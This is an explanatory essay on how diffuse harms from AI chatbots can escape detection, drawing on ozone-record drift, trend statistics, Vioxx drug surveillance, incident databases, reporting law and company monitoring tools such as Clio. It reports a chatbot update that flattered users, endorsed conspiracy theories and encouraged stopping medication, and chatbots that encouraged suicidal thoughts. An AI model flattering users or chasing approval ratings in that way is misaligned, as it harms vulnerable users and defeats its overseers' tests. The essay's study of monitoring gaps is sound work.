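The method worked partly because it compared two measurements of the same air. Ozone over a station changes with the weather and the seasons, but both instruments measure those changes, so subtracting one record from the other removes most of them. After the panel also subtracted the average drift, the monthly differences for the network stayed within about 0.6%, apart from three Octobers. A drift of 3.5% stands out against variation that small, although nobody could have seen it in the satellite record alone.

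The panel then checked the result against Dobson instrument No. 83, the international standard, which had held its calibration to within about 0.5% since 1962. Its operators recalibrated it at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in most of these summers. By 1987, TOMS readings had fallen by 3.4% relative to those from No. 83. The panel also considered whether a real rise in ozone pollution could explain the gap, since TOMS responds only partly to ozone near the ground. That would have taken an increase of about 20 DU in the lower atmosphere, but balloon measurements at Mauna Loa showed a decrease of 1.3 DU between the summers of 1983 and 1986.

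TOMS and SBUV had meanwhile agreed to within half a percent through 1986. But they used the same plate, so they were not independent measurements for this purpose, and their agreement did not confirm that both were accurate.

Correcting a station's data could reverse its trend. The published readings from Belsk in Poland implied that ozone there was rising by 0.68 ± 0.37 DU a year from 1970. After the staff recalculated their readings to account for past calibrations, the trend was −0.40 ± 0.29 DU a year. When a station's data disagreed with the satellite, a neighbouring station or temperatures in the stratosphere, the panel asked for the station's calibration records and corrected the data only if those records justified it. Without this rule, the panel could have ended up adjusting the stations until they matched a drifting satellite.

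An error common to all the stations would still have entered the corrected satellite record. Checks against No. 83 could not fully rule out such an error, because the network's own calibration depended on that instrument. The panel reviewed the history of No. 83 and found no problem. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that averaging many stations before estimating a trend hides a drift at any one of them. Estimating a separate trend for each station exposes the drift, because the faulty station's trend differs from those of its neighbours.

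The panel's main results, as Watson and colleagues summarise them, were these:

| Record | Area and period | Decrease in total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Dobson stations, whole year | 30–64°N, 1969–1986 | 1.7 to 3.0% |
| Dobson stations, winter | 30–64°N, 1969–1986 | 2.3 to 6.2% |
| Satellite, corrected | 53°S–53°N, October 1978–October 1985 | about 2 to 3% |

The drift of about 3.5% was therefore larger than the real change over nearly the same years. If the drift had gone the other way, the satellite would have shown ozone slightly increasing. Chemicals did not cause all of the corrected 2 to 3% decrease. The Sun's activity was declining over those seven years, and theory attributed a decrease of 0.7 to 2% to that decline. The ground record covered two complete solar cycles, so the panel could estimate the Sun's effect much better from it.

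### How many years a trend takes to show

Even with a stable instrument and a suitable model, it takes years to separate a small trend from natural variation. This is partly because an unusually high or low month tends to be followed by another like it, and a run of such months can look like a trend.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with yearly ozone averages from Arosa between 1933 and 1982. They fitted straight lines to nine overlapping ten-year periods. The slopes ranged from a rise of 1.75 Dobson units a year to a fall of 1.92, and they varied 46% more than the usual error formula implied. The problem is worse in monthly averages over large regions. In near-global satellite data, the correlation between one month and the next was about 0.84, and an analyst who ignored it would report a standard error less than a third of its true size.

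Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for how long a monitor must wait:

$$n^* = \left[\frac{3.3\,\sigma}{|\omega|}\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}}\,\right]^{2/3}$$

- $n^*$ is the number of years of monthly data needed for a 90% chance of detecting the trend at the 5% significance level.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the monthly values once the seasonal pattern and the trend have gone, in other words the size of the noise.
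- $\omega$ is the true trend per year, in the same units as $\sigma$. The bars mean that its direction does not matter.
- $\varphi$ is the correlation between the noise in one month and the noise in the next. It is 0 if the months are unrelated and close to 1 if the noise changes very slowly.

The 3.3 comes from the standard of proof. If an analyst accepts a trend only when the estimate is at least twice its standard error, the true trend must be about 3.3 standard errors in size for the analyst to detect it nine times out of ten. The exponent is 2/3 because the standard error of a trend is inversely proportional to the number of years in the record raised to the power of 3/2.

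Weatherhead and colleagues work through a case where the noise is 10%, the correlation between months is 0.5 and the trend is 0.5% a year. The formula gives [(3.3 × 10 / 0.5) × √(1.5 / 0.5)]^(2/3), or between 23 and 24 years to detect the trend, and their table has 23.4. If the months were unrelated, 16.3 years would be enough.

The formula applies to any monthly series that behaves roughly this way, so it can also be used for a social indicator. In a hypothetical example, a country's monthly rate of new depression cases has noise of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, and AI use raises the rate by 1% a year.

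| Noise (σ) | Correlation (φ) | Trend per year (ω) | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 23.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.5% | 16.3 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1% | about 9 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5% | about 15 |

The third row closely matches the earlier example, in which AI use raised the yearly rate of depression from 20 to 21 in 1,000. If that 5% increase built up evenly over five years, the rate would grow by about 1% a year. A monitor would need about nine years of such growth to be fairly sure of detecting it, but the harm would reach its full size after five. The rate would then stay flat, and a straight line would fit the record less and less well.

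These waiting times are uncertain, because a monitor has to estimate the noise and the correlation from past data. For ozone at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that with only two years of earlier data to estimate the correlation, the 95% interval would run from 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, it would run from about 11 to 17. A monitor that started collecting data when a product came out would have no data from before the release to make even this estimate.

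In the formula, the size of the expected change matters as much as the noise, so the best place to look is not always where natural variation is smallest, which is where ozone scientists had looked. Weatherhead and colleagues show this with measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground. If the trend were 5% a decade everywhere, it would take 16 years to detect in El Paso and 20 in Detroit. But past ozone losses implied a trend of only 1.7% a decade in El Paso, compared with 3.2% in Detroit. These expected trends would take 33 years to detect in El Paso and 26 in Detroit.

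### Steps in the record

Over the course of a long record, staff usually replace an instrument, move a station or change a procedure, and every reading after that is a little higher or lower than it would otherwise have been. Weatherhead and colleagues call this a level shift. If nobody knows its size, an analyst has to estimate the shift and the trend together, and the two are easy to confuse.

A shift delays detection of the trend most when it comes halfway through the record. An unknown part of the difference between the start and end of the record is then due to the shift, so the analyst can estimate the trend only from the slopes within the two halves. Each half alone gives a slope with about 2.8 times the standard error of the full record, and combining the two reduces that to twice. Detecting the same trend can therefore take a record up to 59% longer, which would turn the nine years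 in the depression example into nearly 15. A shift a quarter or three-quarters of the way through lengthens the required record by about a third.

Ignoring the shift is worse, because it creates a false trend. Weatherhead and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the months are unrelated. It implies that a 5% jump halfway through a nine-year record would look like a trend of about 0.8% a year. That is nearly as large as the 1% the monitor is meant to detect, so the jump could imitate the harm or hide most of it, depending on its direction.

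Updates to AI models might act as level shifts, though this is only an inference from the statistics, and nobody has shown it for a measured harm. The clearest case would be a figure that an AI company produces with its own software, such as the share of conversations that a classifier labels as showing distress. If the company replaced the classifier, the share could jump overnight without any change in the users. A new chatbot model could also shift the share, because people might write to it differently or because it might really be safer or more harmful than the old one. A new classifier wouldn't affect national depression statistics, but they have level shifts of their own, for instance when doctors adopt a new questionnaire.

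Frequent shifts would be far more damaging than a single one. If the depression indicator had a shift of unknown size every year, only the slope within each year would count as evidence, and by the same reasoning the wait would grow from nine years to several centuries. The monitor would then have to find another way to measure the shifts.

The usual solution is to run the old and new instruments side by side for a while, as Shanklin did at Halley. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate the benefit for a ten-year record with a correlation of 0.5 and a shift in the middle. If the size of the shift is unknown, the standard error of the trend is about 1.8 times what it would be with no shift. A good comparison between the instruments reduces this to about 1.2 times. An AI company could do something similar by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations.

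A change in who or what is counted can also distort a record. Rowland and colleagues showed this with Belsk and Bismarck, North Dakota, where ozone peaks about a month apart. Both stations had data from 1963 and similar winter losses. When the panel treated the Bismarck record as if it began in 1975 and combined the two, the apparent losses moved to different months. The panel therefore excluded a large group of Soviet stations, whose useful records began in 1972, from its averages. A chatbot's users also change as it spreads. If later users are older or less healthy than the first, the rate of illness among users will rise even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

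### When more people do not help

A monitor could avoid the long wait by comparing people who use AI with people who don't over a single year. In the depression example, this means telling a rate of 2.1% from a rate of 2.0%. The required number of people in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.021 × 0.979) / (0.021 − 0.020)² ≈ 315,000.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The next bracket adds together the two groups' chance variation in whether a person becomes ill. The last term is the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small effect takes many more people. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number needed.

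With 315,000 people in each group, the expected number of cases would be 6,300 among non-users and 6,615 among users. Chance would typically move the difference between the groups by about 112 cases, so an excess of 315 would usually be convincing. A survey of a few thousand people could not detect an increase this small, but national health records or the users of a large chatbot could easily provide a large enough sample.

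But the calculation assumes that the two groups would have had the same rate without AI. A difference of 0.1 percentage points could easily have other causes. Suppose that people who live alone have a depression rate of 3% and everyone else has a rate of 2%, and that 30% of AI users live alone but only 20% of non-users do. That by itself makes the rate among users 0.1 points higher, so the study would seem to find the expected harm even if AI had no effect. If living alone were instead more common among non-users by the same margin, the study would miss a real harm of 0.1 points.

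Adding people does not reduce this error. With 10 million in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.012 points either side of the estimate. If AI had no effect but users were more likely to live alone, the study would report a precise but false effect of 0.1 points. An analyst who knew which people lived alone could adjust for that, but other differences missing from the records could still bias the estimate.

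## Why do incident reports miss these harms?

Most public monitoring of AI starts with a person who believes that an AI system has hurt somebody and says so, whereas a statistical search for extra depression starts by counting everyone who becomes ill. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and its entry in a public database. The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise it as a failure of AI. A record of it has to survive and reach a person who will report it. Then the database has to collect the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

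In the hypothetical example, where AI use raises the yearly rate of depression from 20 to 21 in 1,000, many of the 2.1 million cases would pass the first stage, because patients and doctors do notice depression. Nearly all the extra cases would fail at the second stage, because only about 1 case in 21 would be an extra one, which gives doctors good reason not to blame the AI system. The link would be even harder to see if the depression began three years after a patient first used a chatbot. Neither the patient nor the doctor would be likely to connect the two, and the medical record would probably not mention the chatbot.

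A case must pass all six stages to reach a database, so the losses compound. If half the cases that reached each stage passed it, about 1 in 64 would get through all six. If almost none pass the second stage, a simpler reporting form or a faster editor makes almost no difference.

### Two databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors sent in articles they happened to read, though some also searched for them. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident.

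The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automatic, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A language model sorts clusters of articles from a news service. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, so the monitor may count a lawsuit several times if it stays in the news for a year.

Incident databases miss these harms mainly because somebody has to find the pattern and write about it before a database can record it, as happened with the YouTube entry in the AI Incident Database. The definitions are a smaller obstacle. The AI Incident Database asks for an alleged "harm or near harm event", which suits a single occurrence, but the OECD's definition also covers a series of events and harm that AI causes indirectly, so a rise in depression could qualify.

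Mengesha and colleagues conclude that both databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. They base this on earlier research and on how the databases get their material, since nobody can count the missing incidents. An American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media is very likely to be included. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

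### Separating harm from exposure

A raw count of incidents depends on how dangerous AI is, how many people use it and how readily people report problems. To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which countable harm matters and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and the rate of harm per unit of exposure both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but the rate falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but the rate rises, and "receding" if both fall. If the evidence is too weak to choose, the analyst labels the trend "unclassifiable".

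Their main example is US users seeking support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
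| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The incident databases could not have supplied these numbers. A search of the OECD monitor found 77 matching entries for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained, involving four people. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

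The estimates in the table are based instead on user numbers and on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. It reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to both years and to every company's chatbot. They estimated that all chatbots together had 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, drawing straight lines between known figures to fill the gaps. The estimated growth in exposure therefore reflects only the growth in users, and would miss any increase in people's willingness to confide in chatbots.

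The researchers estimated the harmful share from OpenAI's tests of its own models. They assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore based on test results rather than observations of real conversations. Because OpenAI chose challenging conversations for the tests, the true share was probably lower in both years.

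Yearly totals also don't show changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, and counting one conversation per user, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). The number rose to well over 100,000 a week by July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The yearly total grew even though the weekly number ended slightly below its starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a spike followed by a reversal looks like a steady change under their method.

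The researchers classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. To test this, they ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. The 58.6% depends on error margins that the researchers set by rough judgement, so it is not a measured probability that chatbots became safer.

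The method is a clear improvement on counting news stories, but it works only if somebody already suspects the harm and can count it. It therefore works for harmful replies, which a reader can recognise, but not for the extra cases of depression. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms", and that harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report call for surveys and company data instead.

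### Vioxx and the limits of waiting for reports

Drug regulators have already dealt with a product that made a common illness more common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (generic name rofecoxib) in May 1999. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). Many of its users were older people with arthritis, among whom heart attacks are common even without the drug. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, told a hearing that a man aged 65 to 74 had a one-in-50 chance of a heart attack that year (HealthDay, 2005). That is 20 in 1,000, the same as the ordinary rate of depression in the hypothetical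 example.

Graham had begun to worry in 2000. He told a Senate committee that millions of people would take the drug and heart attacks were fairly common, so even a small increase in risk could seriously harm tens of thousands (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

For most drugs, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what the World Health Organization's database of these reports would have shown about Vioxx. The first report of a heart attack suspected to be caused by the drug arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after approval. The reports crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning only in the last quarter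 of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 of these heart attack reports, with large bursts in 2006 and 2008, but 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Publicity, and perhaps lawyers looking for clients, had prompted people to report. The number of reports therefore rose fastest when nobody was taking the drug, which made it a misleading measure of current harm.

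Health records would have given an earlier warning, because doctors and hospitals record a heart attack whether or not anybody suspects a drug. Patadia and colleagues searched seven European databases covering 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, the heart attack rate during Vioxx use was 4.5 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 6.72). But the method did not adjust for other differences between the two groups, and the ratio later settled at about 2. Getting access to the records would also have taken six months to a year.

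Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried to account for those differences, using records from British family doctors. They first compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than those who had stopped more than six months earlier, and the increase would have been detectable after three years on the market. The researchers then compared each patient's prescriptions just before the event with their prescriptions in earlier periods, which removes the effect of differences between patients that don't change over time. This gave an 83% higher risk, detectable after two years, but the method could exaggerate the harm. While a drug is becoming more popular, patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period whatever its effects.

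In both reconstructions, the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to check. A regulator searching thousands of combinations in 2000 would have had to pick this one out from many false alarms.

The FDA did have a warning that year, from a trial in which Merck compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the same Senate committee that a placebo would have left patients in intolerable pain.

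A later trial did include a placebo, because its participants took Vioxx to prevent growths in the colon. It found an increased risk only from 18 months onwards. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimated 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease. A shorter trial could easily have missed this increase. Another placebo-controlled trial, in Alzheimer's patients, had shown no increase at 14 months.

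Meanwhile, Graham and researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, had spent almost three years studying its patients. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) identified 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease over 2.3 million person-years and matched each with four similar patients. It compared Vioxx users with people taking celecoxib, a rival drug for the same complaints, who were more like them than non-users would have been. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with Vioxx as with celecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32), and 3.58 times as high at Vioxx doses above 25 mg a day (1.27 to 10.11). Naproxen gave no protection, which undermined Merck's explanation of the first trial.

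Kweder defended the FDA's decision to wait for trials, because smoking, high blood pressure and other strong causes of heart disease make such studies difficult to interpret. Graham thought the agency was demanding near-certainty of harm before acting. Both had a point. The studies disagreed, but by the time of the withdrawal the FDA had known for more than four years about a possible fivefold risk from one trial. More reports from doctors would not have settled how to interpret that trial.

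The harm may even have been visible in national totals. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of hospital records, found that hospital stays for heart attacks increased by 18.5% while Vioxx was on sale. Heart attack stays rose and fell with prescriptions of Vioxx and celecoxib, while stays for three other conditions did not. Two trends that rise and fall together are better evidence of a link than two that only rise, but a change in how hospitals diagnosed heart attacks could still explain part of the increase.

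### Active surveillance

After Vioxx, a 2007 US law required the FDA to set up active surveillance, which means routinely searching whole-population records for raised rates of harm instead of waiting for doctors to report cases. The resulting Sentinel System went into full operation in 2016 with data on at least 100 million people, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. It now receives new data on about 138.7 million people. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* counts more than 120 drug studies that have contributed to the agency's decisions or discussions since 2016.

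The FDA's Sentinel system relies largely on insurance claims, which record both the prescription and the later illness. The FDA can therefore calculate how often an illness occurs among people taking a drug and compare that with the rate among people taking another drug. Neither calculation is possible from incident reports alone. Insurance claims can record a chatbot user's later illness, but they don't record the chatbot use.

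Even for drugs, the FDA has mostly used Sentinel to investigate questions someone had already raised. After more than ten years of this work, the agency plans to extend Sentinel to open-ended searches for unknown harms, a change that Citeline's *FDA's Sentinel Strategy* describes as a long process.

### What the law requires

Stein and Dunlop (2024) wrote in *Safe beyond sale* that companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes. Two years later, Mengesha and colleagues described the new legal reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York as narrow and fragmented.

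The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Providers of both have a duty to report serious incidents and to keep monitoring after release, though for general-purpose models the monitoring duty is in an accompanying code of practice. The last column of the table applies each rule to the rise in depression from 20 to 21 in 1,000.

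| Rule | Who must act | What it requires | Would the rise trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | No, because nobody could identify an incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | Report serious incidents to the EU AI Office | No, for the same reason |
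| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data after release | No, unless the provider chose to study users' health and found the rise |
| EU code of practice, Measure 3.5 | Providers of systemic-risk models | Collect and analyse data after release | No, with the same exception |
| California, SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | No, because there would be no such event to report |
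| New York, RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models, from 2027 | Report much the same events as in California | No, for the same reason |

Even a harm as large as 100,000 extra cases of depression could go unreported, because a company can report only what it knows about. The two monitoring duties come closest to closing this gap. They call for data from inside and outside the company but don't specify a method of analysis. A provider could meet them by tracking errors and complaints, without comparing its users' health with other people's.

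If a company did find the rise, it might have to report it in the EU, although Mengesha and colleagues say that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Even if it did report the rise, the public might not hear of it, because the EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports they receive, and neither state law requires public disclosure.

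*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a reporting system to monitor how AI affects people after release. SB 53, which the governor signed three months later, was narrower than this advice.

### What reports can find

Reports are still the best way to discover problems that no researcher has thought to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to complain online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's own tests had not caught the problem, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the complaints worked partly by luck, because the flattery affected many users at once and was funny enough to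 spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines, but Dai and colleagues found no comparable response from OpenAI.

Dai and colleagues propose a permanent reporting scheme that would not depend on a complaint going viral. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience, and the organisation running the scheme would analyse the reports together and decide in advance what pattern would make it act. Analysing the reports matters as much as collecting them. A US consumer finance agency, for example, passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted.

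Their best precedent is the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers then analysed the database reports and found that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that officials could have seen this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start. Scientists studying ozone in the Northern Hemisphere had similarly missed a winter loss because they fitted one trend to the whole year.

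In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that governments should require companies to report actual events, because companies know far more than regulators about how their products fail, and such a duty leaves them less room to choose which risks to disclose. After studying reporting systems for medicine, transport and digital security, they recommend that mandatory reports at first cover only a few severe, clearly defined events, with voluntary reports for the rest. This would keep trivial complaints from overwhelming regulators, but it would leave the reporting of diffuse harms voluntary. They also accept that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without figures on use, and that a reporting system works only if people can tell when something reportable has happened.

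Both limits would apply to the extra cases of depression. If 1% of users who became depressed filed a report, the extra cases would raise the number of reports from 20,000 a year to 21,000. A newspaper story that raised the share who reported from 1% to 1.05% would produce the same increase even if the AI did no harm. The number of Vioxx reports varied with publicity by far more than that.

Myocarditis was easier to find because it is uncommon in young men, so a modest number of cases looked unusual. Reports about AI are likely to work best for similarly distinctive harms, such as a delusion in which the chatbot plays a part. Reports can also show that people have started using a product in a new way. Dai and colleagues describe work in which researchers studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that reports of using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased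 substantially after OpenAI released a new model in May 2024. Anyone following the forum could have seen this increase almost as it happened. The posts could not show how common such use was or whether it did any harm, but they gave researchers a reason to start measuring both.

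## What can AI companies see in their own data, and what do they filter out?

AI companies hold usage data, which are records of how people use their systems, on a scale that no outside researcher can match. For example, forum posts can show that people have begun to confide in ChatGPT, but only OpenAI can count how many do. Companies can also run experiments on their users. When OpenAI released the flattering update of April 2025, it relied on good test results despite some testers' unease.

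### An update that passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a few days later a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI tests a new model offline by giving it prepared questions and scoring its replies on mathematics, coding, general chat and personality. Safety tests mostly cover the harm a malicious user could do, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. It compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they use the product.

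Offline results for this update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody specifically reported sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process did not yet include their work. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

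The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of user rating that the test measured. Developers train a chatbot by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, their ratings push the model towards flattery in training and then make the flattering model look better in the test. Similarly,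 NASA's two satellite instruments gave matching readings while both drifted, because they shared a diffuser plate. The testers' impressions did not depend on user ratings, so they were closer to an independent measurement.

In 1984, NASA's team had a correct, alarming reading, but it put more trust in the source of a reassuring reading that was wrong. OpenAI was in a similar position, except that the satellite team had a number to investigate, while OpenAI had an impression that something was "slightly off". Such impressions are hard to weigh, and a company that stopped for every one might release very little.

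OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give testers' judgement more weight, sometimes try new versions on volunteers first, and rely more on users' long-term satisfaction.

A gradual change would still be harder to catch than this sudden one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had made the model slightly more flattering, all five could have passed a test that compared each version only with the one before it. Nobody has shown that this happened. Scoring every version on the same sycophancy test would be a better way to find out.

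### Sorting a million chats without reading them

A company can also look for patterns in ordinary conversations. Anthropic uses Clio to do this with its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
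2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts similar answers into groups. The analyst chooses how many groups there will be, often thousands.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few different users.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.
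6. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones, which an analyst can explore.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Reviewers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries of them accurate. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a company could afford to repeat the analysis often.

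Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. The company also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

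Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a first trial with outside research groups. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats.

### Does the filter remove rare or new patterns?

Anthropic sets a minimum group size because a rare topic might be specific to one person. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 chats as an example of such a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 50 and 1 conversation in 10,000 shows a new and worrying pattern. A sample of 250,000 conversations, about the size Anthropic used for each outside study in 2026, would contain about 25 such conversations. Clio would discard them even if it correctly put them in their own group. On a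 service with 100 million conversations a day, the same pattern would occur 10,000 times a day.

With a larger sample of 1.5 million conversations, Clio would have about 150 examples, well above the minimum. But Clio puts every conversation into some group, so a rare pattern can still disappear into a larger group whose title describes something else. In the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic says it merges some groups that are too small, so a single published group may combine different activities. About 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one group. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimums substantially to protect privacy, which will make rare patterns harder to see. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not suited to finding rare behaviour, even behaviour that could have serious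 consequences.

In the three outside studies, staff also withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups by hand. Among groups that described misuse, they edited only those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

NASA's 180 DU flag also set unusual data aside, but it marked low readings without deleting them, and a sudden rise in the number of flags alerted the team. Clio's minimum removes a small group from the results whether or not it is unusual. If Anthropic published the number of conversations discarded in each run, outsiders could at least notice a sudden rise.

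When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio for investigations, it keeps the small groups that this filter would remove, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to individual accounts. A new kind of misuse is therefore more likely to be missing from published research than from what the company can see internally. The flagged ozone readings in 1984 were similarly known internally but not yet published.

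A diffuse harm can involve common conversations, so the filter is not the main obstacle to finding it. In the depression example, the people affected might talk to a chatbot about homework, recipes or feeling lonely. Their chats would fall into groups far larger than any minimum size, and no label would identify the extra cases of depression.

### What the companies have found

The 0.15% figure for suicidal planning that Mengesha and colleagues used comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users who showed signs of each of three problems. The last column converts these shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

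| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

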